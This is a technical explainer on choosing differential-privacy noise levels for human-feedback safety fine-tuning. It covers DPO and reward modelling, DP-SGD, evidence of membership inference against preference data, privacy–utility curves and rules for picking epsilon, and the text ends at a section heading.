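# Choosing how much privacy noise to add to human feedback in safety fine-tuning

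## Human feedback and differential privacy

Developers use human feedback to make language models safer. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person's data from the output of a computation. Developers meet that limit by adding random noise to the data or to the training. The comparisons can reveal an annotator's beliefs or a user's illness, but noise strong enough to hide these details also makes it harder for the model to learn what to refuse.

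*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example of what one comparison can contain. A 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area writes about having early-onset Parkinson's disease, hand tremors and disturbed sleep. The engineer's neurologist has suggested switching from the drug Azilect to a dopamine agonist. The engineer is worried about impulse control problems and asks how often the switch succeeds. An informative answer describes the switch as a common strategy that brings many patients relief, while a cautious one refers the engineer back to the neurologist. Suppose the engineer marks the cautious answer as better.

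A record with no name in it may still identify someone through a combination of age, job, region and diagnosis. In other records, the choice itself is sensitive. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that choices on political or ethical prompts can expose an annotator's stance or group membership, which could lead to harassment or job discrimination. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related worry that when a product improves through its users' feedback, the model might later repeat one user's instructions.

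### From a preference to a training signal

Training needs a number, and the engineer has supplied only a choice. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other one. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

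The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, the probability is 50%, and with a gap of 2, the person prefers the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference labels. Its loss on one record is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the cautious answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Lowering the loss therefore raises the cautious answer's score and lowers the informative answer's score. If the engineer had chosen the informative answer, lowering the loss would move both scores the other way.

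Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to score well:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second penalises the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Most developers who take this route optimise the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During PPO the language model receives scores for answers it has just written, and never trains directly on the engineer's pair of answers.

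Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that equation for $r$ gives a score in terms of the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

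$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The loss falls as training raises the probability of the cautious answer, relative to the reference model, more than that of the informative one. If training has made the cautious answer 20 times as likely as before and left the informative answer's probability unchanged, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the score gap is 0.3 and the modelled preference for the cautious answer is 57%. Here the language model trains directly on the engineer's record, which affects what can leak.

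### The definition, and what ε means

Take a dataset $D$ that contains the engineer's record and a dataset $D'$ in which some other record stands in its place. Datasets that differ in this way are neighbours. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

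*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is the standard textbook on the subject. Neighbouring datasets can be defined as differing in a single label or in everything one person contributed, and what a given ε protects depends on which definition is used.

The privacy budget ε limits how much a trained model can change an observer's odds. Suppose someone knows the engineer's prompt and both answers, inspects the trained model, and guesses which answer the engineer marked. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new odds that it was the cautious answer are the old odds times the probability of seeing this model if the engineer chose the cautious answer, divided by the probability of seeing it if the engineer chose the informative one. With δ at zero, the definition keeps the ratio of those two probabilities between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. Jiang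 and colleagues prove that this holds whatever further analysis the observer runs. At ε = 1, the odds change by at most a factor of 2.72, so an observer who starts out 50% confident in one answer can become at most 73% confident in it.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 50% belief can rise to | A 1% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ×1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | ×1.65 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
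| 1 | ×2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | ×54.6 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | ×2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may still learn very little at ε = 8, but the formal guarantee no longer rules out the attacker becoming nearly certain.

The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for failure. Roughly, the ε bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Course notes from OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project, explain that δ should be far below 1/n, because a procedure that publishes one of $n$ records in full, chosen at random, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The notes suggest $2^{-50}$ as an ideal. Machine learning practice is looser. Jiang and colleagues set δ to a tenth of 1/n when they tested private training on Anthropic-HH, a public set of about 161,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. That δ alone would permit a procedure that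 publishes one random record in one training run out of ten.

### Sensitivity, post-processing, composition and groups

How much noise a given ε requires depends on sensitivity, the most that one record can change the result. Suppose a developer wants to publish how many of 1,000 users marked a cautious answer as better. Changing one user's label moves the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, and Boston University lecture notes set out why this keeps the ratio of any output's probabilities with and without the change between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so a count of 620 is still useful, but a count of 3, such as the number of users who flagged a rare and dangerous answer, is not.

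In *Differential Privacy*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) list post-processing immunity, composition and group privacy among the inherent properties of differential privacy. Post-processing immunity means that computing on a released result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. For example, a developer who has trained a reward model privately can use it to score a million new answers about Parkinson's disease without weakening the guarantee. Cho and Sun build their method on this property. They apply differential privacy only to reward learning, and everything done afterwards with the reward model is post-processing.

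Using the data again increases the privacy loss, and composition gives the total. If a developer trains a reward model on the engineer's record at ε = 1 and later trains a classifier on the same record at ε = 0.5, the two releases together satisfy ε = 1.5, and their δs also add. The losses do not add when the computations use different people's data. Wu and colleagues relied on this when they divided their data between supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, assuming that each user appears in only one part.

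Group privacy extends the bound to several records at once. When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. If the engineer has rated ten conversations about the illness and each record has ε = 0.5, the ten together have ε = 5. This protects a frequent user only weakly, because an observer's odds can change by a factor of up to 148.

The same arithmetic also limits what a model can learn. Suppose only three records in a dataset show a particular kind of harm. At ε = 0.1 per record, replacing those three with unrelated records changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most 1.35. No training method that satisfies this guarantee can therefore reliably learn about the harm from those records alone.

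### One step of DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent computes a gradient for each record in a small batch. The gradient is the direction to change the parameters to lower the loss. Ordinary training has no fixed sensitivity because a single odd record can produce a very long gradient. Abadi and colleagues dealt with this in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which introduced the moments accountant and the algorithm now known as DP-SGD.

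One step starts from a random batch. The algorithm computes the gradient $g_i$ of each record separately and clips it, which means shrinking it to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer:

$$\bar g_i = g_i \,\big/\, \max\left(1, \frac{\lVert g_i \rVert}{C}\right).$$

With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 4 from the engineer's record shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.5 from another record stays as it is. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, divides by the batch size $L$, and moves the parameters with learning rate $\eta$:

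$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

The noise is proportional to $C$ because one record can add at most $C$ to the sum. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that the noisy gradient is already private, so applying it to the model is post-processing.

With a batch of 64 records, each gradient clipped to length 1, the sum of the gradients has length 64 at most. If $\sigma = 1$ and the model has one million trainable parameters, the noise has a length of about 1,000, because it is added independently to each of the million coordinates. Training can still work, since the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels, while a gradient that thousands of records share keeps accumulating. A pattern that occurs in only three records, however, contributes a total length of at most 3 per pass through the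 data. Under the DPO loss, clipping also shortens most the gradients of records that the model gets wrong, because, other things equal, a record's gradient is longer the more the model's current ranking disagrees with the label.

Each training step uses the data again, so privacy loss accumulates by composition over thousands of steps. A privacy accountant is a procedure that tracks the total. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant gives a tighter bound than simple addition and can prove values of ε below 10 for realistic training runs. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes DP-SGD as highly sensitive to the clipping threshold, noise multiplier, learning rate and batch size, so two teams with the same ε can end up with models that perform very differently.

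### What the guarantee leaves out

The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* page explains that any output an algorithm produces with one person's information in the database is almost as likely without it. This guarantee doesn't prevent a model from revealing facts about a population. Suppose a model learns from many records that patients who switch to dopamine agonists often worry about compulsive gambling. An employer who knows that an engineer has been prescribed one of these drugs could then infer that the engineer has this worry. The guarantee still holds, because the employer could have inferred the same thing if the engineer had never given feedback, but the engineer may still consider it a breach of privacy.

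Noise added during fine-tuning also doesn't protect information the base model has already learned. If the engineer once told the same story on a public forum and that post was in the pre-training data, the model may reproduce it at any ε. Jiang and colleagues state this limitation of their own method.

They also point out that many developers run a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO, and that this round uses the labels without noise. A budget that counts only the DPO stage is then too low. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by fine-tuning equally on both answers in each pair. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official US guidance on how to judge a stated budget.

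### Evidence that preference data leak

The most direct evidence comes from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. Feng, Kasa and colleagues designed such an attack for preference pairs in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024). It compares how much more likely the preferred and rejected answers are under the trained model than under a reference model. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random training pair gets a higher attack score than a random unseen pair, so guessing would score 0.5. For Mistral-7B trained on Stack Exchange answers, the attack reached 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the attack to audit mixed preference data.

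The size of the leak depends on the task. On film reviews, where the model only had to produce positive text, the same attack on the DPO model scored 0.56. The attacker also needs a suitable reference model, which is realistic for open models but much less so for closed ones.

A privacy budget limits how accurate this kind of attack can be. Swapping a training pair for an unseen pair changes one record, so with record-level protection and negligible δ, the attacker can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as wrong. That caps AUROC at 0.73 for ε = 1, and any ε below about 2.6 would have ruled out an AUROC of 0.93. Larger budgets allow more accurate attacks. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that, on another preference dataset, private fine-tuning did not sufficiently mitigate membership inference, while training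 on private synthetic data brought the attack close to random guessing.

Fine-tuned models can also leak the preference labels they were trained on. Jiang and colleagues measured how well an attacker could guess which answer people preferred, then subtracted what the attacker could already guess from the base model or from general patterns. After this subtraction, ordinary DPO gave the attacker an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points on training pairs. Randomised response, which flips some labels at random before training, reduced the advantage to below one point at ε = 0.5.

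Models can also reproduce training text. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) counted an example as memorised if the model could complete it almost exactly and a control model that had never seen it could not. Models fine-tuned directly on the examples memorised 17.6% of them. When the examples were used only to train the reward model, the figure was 0.9%. Direct preference learning, using a method related to DPO, gave 18% to 19.5%, but on different base models, so the comparison is loose. However, direct fine-tuning reproduced fake personal file paths in half of completions, while direct preference learning did so in only 0.6%.

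In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted training data without any prior knowledge of it. They gave open models only the opening markers of a chat and generated text from there. Some of the output matched reinforcement learning questions from the training set word for word. Their results concern prompts and example answers, not preference labels, but the engineer's prompt is the kind of text at risk.

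Routing the data through a reward model thus seems to protect the final language model fairly well, but the reward model retains some information about its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each of two preference datasets and compared its accuracy on pairs it had and had not seen. In one dataset it had memorised traits of users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom came from a single recruitment wave. They also found that reward models generalise easily to answers that comply with a request, but have to memorise refusals. Differential privacy limits memorisation of individual records, so refusals may be among the first things it removes, which would be a problem for safety training. This is an inference, since they did not train with privacy noise.

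## Drawing a privacy–utility curve and choosing a point on it

Private training is very sensitive to its settings, so models trained at the same ε can be good or bad. A privacy–utility curve shows the best quality a developer can get at each ε. Researchers have studied these curves closely in federated learning, where clients such as phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only model updates to a server.

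Drawing the curve starts with choosing a measure for each axis. The privacy axis in federated learning is usually ε for all of one client's data. The utility axis is usually average test loss or accuracy, so the curve leaves out anything the average misses. *Belt and Braces* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that clipping and noise can lower accuracy on underrepresented classes and groups, a drop that may barely change the average.

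The developer then lists the settings that affect either measure. The main ones are the noise level σ, the number of training rounds T, the fraction q of clients that take part in each round, and the total number of clients K. The clipping threshold also matters. According to Ren and colleagues, a threshold that is too low biases the updates and can stop training from converging, while one that is too high leads to more noise than necessary.

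At each privacy budget, the developer tries many combinations of these settings. Researchers often keep one configuration and vary only ε. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three fixed configurations that used equal amounts of computing and found that the best one changes with the privacy budget. A curve from a single configuration therefore overstates how much utility is lost by adding privacy.

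Finally, the developer discards the dominated settings. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining settings are Pareto optimal and form the Pareto front, from which the developer chooses.

### The Pareto relation in federated learning

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for the front in *A Theoretical Analysis of Efficiency Constrained Utility-Privacy Bi-Objective Optimization in Federated Learning*. In their setup, the server picks qK clients in each round. Each one trains on its own data, clips its update to a maximum length c, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and uploads the result. The server averages the uploads into a new model.

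They write the privacy leakage as

$$\varepsilon_p = C\,c\,\frac{\sqrt{qT\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma\sqrt{K}},$$

where C is an unspecified constant. The formula follows from the accounting for DP-SGD, in which ε grows with q√T and shrinks as the noise grows relative to one client's contribution. Here qK clients each add their own noise, and independent noises of size σ add up to a total of size σ√(qK). Dividing q√T by σ√(qK) gives √(qT)/(σ√K).

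The √K in this formula is justified only against an attacker who sees just the combined update. If a server reads each upload separately, the noise on each one has size σ, so the server can learn more about each client than the formula implies. This is a weakness because the attackers Gu and colleagues consider can read the exchanged updates.

For utility, they use a theoretical upper bound on how far training remains from convergence. After removing everything that does not depend on σ, T, q or K, they are left with

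$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{k\sigma^2}{qK}.$$

The first term is the penalty for stopping early. The second is the penalty for noise, which falls as the server averages over more clients. The constant k measures how much noise degrades a particular model. Since each round takes about the same time, a limit on training time also limits T.

The best settings follow from a short argument. The square of the leakage is proportional to qT/σ², so for a given loss the developer wants to make (1/T) × (σ²/q) as large as possible. Up to a constant, this is the product of the two terms in the loss. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the best setting has 1/T = kσ²/(qK), or

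$$k\sigma^2 T = qK.$$

At the best setting, stopping early and adding noise contribute equally to the loss. If most of the loss comes from noise, the developer should train for fewer rounds with less noise.

The table gives an example with 40 clients, half of whom take part in each round, and k = 22. Leakage is √(qT)/σ, which is proportional to ε.

| Rounds T | Noise σ | Loss bound | Leakage | Status |
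|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.135 | 0.0400 | 37 | Pareto optimal |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.0200 | 74 | Pareto optimal |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0128 | 141 | Dominated |
| 157 | 0.076 | 0.0127 | 116 | Pareto optimal |

A developer might reach the third row by reducing the noise in the second. Training for longer with more noise, as in the fourth row, gives a slightly lower loss and 18% less leakage than the third. If the time limit allows only 100 rounds, however, the fourth row is unavailable and the third becomes Pareto optimal, because the developer can then lower the loss further only by reducing the noise.

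Along the front, the loss bound is 2/T and the leakage is proportional to T. Their product is therefore constant, so halving the leakage doubles the loss bound. Once the √K in ε is included, the product is inversely proportional to K, so doubling the number of clients halves the ε needed for the same loss bound.

The paper's formal definition requires a Pareto-optimal setting to dominate every other setting, which at most one setting can do. The derivation uses the standard meaning, that no other setting dominates it.

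Gu and colleagues tested the relation on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They divided the images evenly among 40 clients and trained for up to 200 rounds, using many noise levels and seven to nine values of q between 0.125 and 0.625. They averaged the test loss over 30 to 50 random seeds and kept the settings that no other setting dominated.

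| Dataset and model | k | σ for T = 200, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 22 | 0.067 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 110 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 440 | 0.015 |

The noise levels in the last column follow from the relation. They differ by a factor of more than four, so a σ that suits one model is a poor guide for another. The paper reports a strong match between the relation and the settings found in the experiments, but shows this only in plots and gives no measure of fit. Leakage was also calculated from the paper's formula rather than measured with attacks, so the experiments test only the utility side of the theory.

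If the relation holds, a developer who knows k can calculate σ for any T, q and K instead of searching for it. Gu and colleagues estimated k using 10 clients and a tenth of MNIST, which they treated as public, and then applied it to 40 clients. The paper's text gives the estimates as 2.5 for logistic regression and 15 for LeNet, but a figure caption gives 25 and 150, which are much closer to the 22 and 110 from the main tests. A tenfold error in k changes σ by a factor of 3.2.

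The best number of rounds, T, depends on the assumptions behind the analysis. In Gu and colleagues' model, every budget has one best T. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Numbers of Queries and Replies in Federated Learning*, conclude that with Gaussian noise the server should run as many rounds as possible and include every client, unless the budget is so small that not training is better. They assume a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere, and they shrink the learning rate over time, so late rounds do less damage. With Laplace noise and simple composition, the noise level grows in proportion to the number of replies instead of its square root. The best T is then finite, and in most of their experiments the best number of clients per round is one. A developer should treat any formula for T as a starting point and check it on the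 actual model.

### How far a better algorithm can move the curve

A privacy–utility curve describes one training algorithm, and another algorithm may be more accurate with the same noise. *Clients Collaborate* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one such algorithm, FedCEO. Every few rounds, the server stacks the clients' noisy models and filters out weak patterns that the models do not share, since these are likely to be noise. The table compares FedCEO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of standard federated averaging under the same noise.

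| Stated ε | Standard averaging | FedCEO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.48 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.34 | 26.9% | 45.4% |

Standard averaging loses 17 percentage points between the weakest and strongest protection, and FedCEO loses 9. However, FedCEO's true ε may be higher than the table shows, because it works on the separate models before the server averages them. Each client adds only a share of the noise, and the shares reach full strength only after averaging.

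Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the trade-off:

$$\text{utility loss} \times \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat c\,\frac{\sqrt d}{N},$$

where d is the input dimension, N is the total number of clients (K in the previous section's formulas) and ĉ hides constants and logarithms. As in Gu and colleagues' relation, halving ε doubles the guaranteed limit on the loss, and more clients improve the trade-off. The best earlier bounds were of order d/N. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so the improvement looks large, but the hidden constants make it impossible to calculate an actual loss. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks generally do not have, and that the filtered models share a simple low-rank structure.

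An upper bound limits how badly one algorithm can do. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, prove a bound in the other direction, which limits how well a protection method can do:

$$C_1 \le \varepsilon_p + C_2\,\varepsilon_u.$$

ε_u is the utility lost to protection. The leakage ε_p measures how far an attacker's beliefs about the private data move after seeing the protected updates, and C₁ measures how far they would have moved without protection. If the unprotected updates reveal a lot, the protected system must either leak private information or lose utility.

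The proof compares the attacker's beliefs at three points: before seeing any updates, after seeing the protected updates, and after seeing the unprotected ones. The distance from the first point to the third is at most the sum of the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third, by the triangle inequality. The distance from the first to the second is the leakage. The distance from the second to the third can be large only if the protection changed the updates a lot, and Zhang and colleagues assume that large changes hurt performance. Specifically, they assume that not too many of the protected models are nearly as good as the best one.

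This theorem does not help much in choosing ε. It measures leakage as an average change in belief, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while ε is a worst-case bound on odds, so we cannot substitute ε = 1 into the inequality. The constant C₂ can also be huge. It is proportional to e^(2ξ) − 1, where ξ is the largest change in log-probability that any update could cause. If some update could make an attacker 100 times more confident in the right answer, this factor is about 10,000, and the theorem's lower bound on the loss of utility is then tiny. The theorem shows that protection reduces utility under these assumptions, but we need experiments to measure by how much.

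### Data, compute and privacy in language models

The most extensive experiments on language models come from McKenna and colleagues, who asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size, batch size and training steps. Their central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. With gradients clipped to length 1, it is

$$\bar\sigma = \frac{\sigma}{B},$$

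where B is the number of examples in a batch. With σ = 1, a batch of 1,024 gives a ratio of about 0.001, and a batch of 65,536 reduces it by a factor of 64. The noise multiplier σ largely determines the privacy guarantee, but the noise-batch ratio is a better guide to how well the model will learn.

The researchers trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They tested 18 noise-batch ratios from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶, a noiseless baseline and three learning rates. Each run used batches of 1,024 examples and lasted up to 128,000 steps. To predict the result for another batch size, they calculated the noise-batch ratio it would need for a given ε and dataset size, then estimated the loss at that ratio with a function fitted to the measured losses. This let them estimate the outcomes of thousands of private training runs without carrying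 them out.

The table gives the lowest predicted loss (lower is better) for several dataset sizes and privacy budgets, assuming enough compute that adding more would help little.

| People in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
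| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

In the middle of the table, having ten times as many people reduces the loss about as much as making ε 16 times larger. One million people at ε = 64 give a loss of 2.82, and 10 million at ε = 4 give 2.81. A developer who finds the loss on a curve too high may therefore do better to recruit more people than to raise ε. With a billion people, the loss at ε = 4 is almost the same as at ε = 64.

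For a fixed amount of computing, the best model size is smaller with private training. At 10²² floating-point operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, against about 10 billion without privacy. Computation is proportional to model size × batch size × number of steps, so halving the model allows a batch twice as large. This can nearly halve the noise in the average gradient in private training, but helps little without privacy once batches are reasonably big. A smaller model also has fewer coordinates to which noise is added. For privacy budgets between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend roughly 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 without privacy.

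Increasing the batch size B eventually stops helping. As B grows relative to the dataset, each person takes part in more steps, so σ has to rise to keep the same ε. Once B passes roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of people and T is the number of steps, σ rises almost as fast as B and the noise-batch ratio hardly falls. With 10 million people, ε = 4 and 11,000 steps, this threshold is about 190,000 examples per batch, close to the 220,000 given by the fitted model.

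This is also why more compute alone stops lowering the loss. A bigger batch no longer reduces the noise, more steps use up more of the privacy budget, and a bigger model takes in more noise. With data from 10 million people, more compute stops helping at about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations when ε = 1, and at about ten times that when ε = 4. Without privacy protection, it keeps helping even at extreme scales.

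Training with a very large ε still differs from training without noise. McKenna and colleagues found that at ε = 1,000, which provides no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more like the one at ε = 1 than the one without noise. A developer who chooses such a large ε may therefore accept the drawbacks of noise without getting a useful privacy guarantee.

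These predictions rest on one type of model, one dataset and training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model, which is how developers use human feedback, may follow different laws. The method also assumes that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio. A separate test partly contradicted this, because smaller batches gave a lower loss at medium and high ratios. The researchers could not fully explain why.

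In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google reports that it performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person whose writing fills many sequences has weaker protection.

### Rules for choosing a point

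A privacy–utility curve shows how much performance is lost at each level of privacy. It doesn't show what could happen to the people in the data or what the model is for, and whether a loss is acceptable depends on both.

The most common rule is to fix the privacy budget first and then get the best performance within it. The budget should come from a judgement about harm. Suppose a developer decides that nobody who is 50% sure of an annotator's choice should be able to become more than 75% sure. The odds may then rise by a factor of at most 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If someone who is 1% sure may become at most 10% sure, the factor is 11 and ε ≈ 2.4. The main advantage of this rule is that it protects people however badly the model performs. However, the model may be useless at the chosen budget, and the developer should then be ready to abandon the project or collect more data.

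In *Accuracy First* (2017), Ligett, Neel and colleagues set an accuracy target first, then look for the smallest ε that reaches it. Starting with a small budget and doubling it until the model is good enough uses more than the final budget, because every attempt uses the data. Attempts at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 use 3.1 in total, nearly twice the last budget. Their method generates related noise for all the attempts, so that each result is a less noisy version of the one before. Only the last result and the accuracy checks then count toward the total. They applied this to ridge and logistic regression, which are much simpler than language models.

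Accuracy-first selection suits a product that has to meet a minimum standard. But ε has no upper limit unless someone sets one, and the people in the data do not know in advance how much protection they will get. The final ε also depends on the data, so it can reveal something about those people.

Abowd and Schmutte treat the choice as an economic one in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019). They argue that a statistical agency should move along the curve until the benefit to society of a little more accuracy equals the harm from the privacy lost to get it. Everyone shares the same statistics and the same guarantee, so the agency should add up the benefits and harms across the population. On a curve where loss × ε is constant, the best ε halves if people value privacy four times as much. This rule is the most complete in principle,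 but it requires an estimate of how much people value privacy, and such estimates are uncertain.

The people who supply the data may value privacy differently from society as a whole, and they can refuse to take part. Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains*, require that every client end up better off than it would be training alone. Each client i has a weight λᵢ for how much it cares about accuracy relative to privacy. When the clients want to estimate an average together, a noise level that benefits everyone exists exactly when

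$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa^2\rho^2} > 1.$$

Here ρ is the precision of a client's own estimate and κ is the strength of its privacy concerns, which depends on how much its data could reveal. If κ²ρ² is nine times λ for every client, each one adds 0.1 to the sum, and at least 11 clients must join before all of them can benefit. Agreement is easier with more clients because joining then improves accuracy more. The rule assumes that clients know their own weights, and a server using it would have to learn them.

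Choosing the bend in the curve, where further increases in ε start to bring much smaller gains, is appealing because it avoids all these value judgements, but the bend may result from how the graph is drawn. For example, if loss × ε is constant, the curve bends sharply on linear axes but is a straight line on logarithmic ones. Even on linear axes, measuring the loss in units 100 times smaller moves the point where the curve bends most sharply to an ε ten times larger.

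The bend also doesn't reflect how well ε protects the people in the data. For 100 million people, McKenna and colleagues' figures level off between ε = 16 and ε = 64, so someone looking for a bend might choose 16. But at ε = 16, an observer's odds that a particular person is in the data could rise by a factor of nearly 9 million. At most, the bend can show where raising ε further improves performance only slightly, and a developer should not use it to justify an ε that is already too large.

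In the final US government guidelines, Near, Darais and colleagues set no single ε for all uses. They advise judging ε together with whose data it protects, who is trusted with the true data, and how securely those data are stored. For safety training, a reasonable approach is to set a ceiling on ε based on the harm a leak could cause, set a minimum for performance, and look for a setting that meets both. If no setting does, the developer needs more data or a better algorithm, since raising the ceiling after seeing the curve would defeat its purpose.

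### The privacy cost of tuning

Every point on the curve requires a training run, and each run on private data uses some of the privacy budget. If a developer trains one model at each of ε = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the same people's data, the total by simple composition is 15.5, almost twice the largest ε on the curve. Trying ten combinations of settings at each point raises the total to 155. Tighter accounting gives smaller totals, but they still exceed the privacy loss from a single run.

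Tuning on private data adds privacy loss even if the developer deletes the other models. An unusual record could determine which of two learning rates gives the better result, and that choice would then leak information about the record into the published model. Choosing a model by its accuracy on private test data has the same problem. A report that gives only the ε of the winning run is therefore incomplete unless the developer tuned without private data.

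The simplest solution is to tune the settings on public data. Gu and colleagues estimated k this way, but their public images came from the same dataset as their private ones, which is the most favourable case possible. Real public data may differ from the private data in ways that matter, and settings tuned on the public data may then work poorly on the private data.

When no suitable public data exist, the developer can choose settings using the private feedback and count that selection toward the total ε. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2019) proved that if each run, including its score, satisfies ε with δ = 0, then running a random number of trials and releasing only the best can keep the total as low as 3ε. The number of trials must come from a suitable probability distribution and not depend on the results. A developer who wants a total of 3 would train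 each candidate at ε = 1, so the final model has more noise than it would without tuning. Tuning is worthwhile only if better settings make up for that extra noise.

Some choices need no training runs. A privacy accountant can calculate the noise-batch ratio from ε, the number of people, the batch size and the number of steps, without using anyone's data. McKenna and colleagues used such calculations to find where larger batches stop reducing the noise. A developer can do the same before training and save the privacy budget for settings that can only be chosen by experiment, such as the learning rate.

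## Choosing whose data to protect and where to add the noise

Two models can satisfy ε = 1 and protect very different things. One may hide a single preference label from everyone, including the developer, while the other hides everything one person wrote, but only from people who see the finished model. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only after the developer has decided whose data to protect and from whom.

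### Labels, records and users

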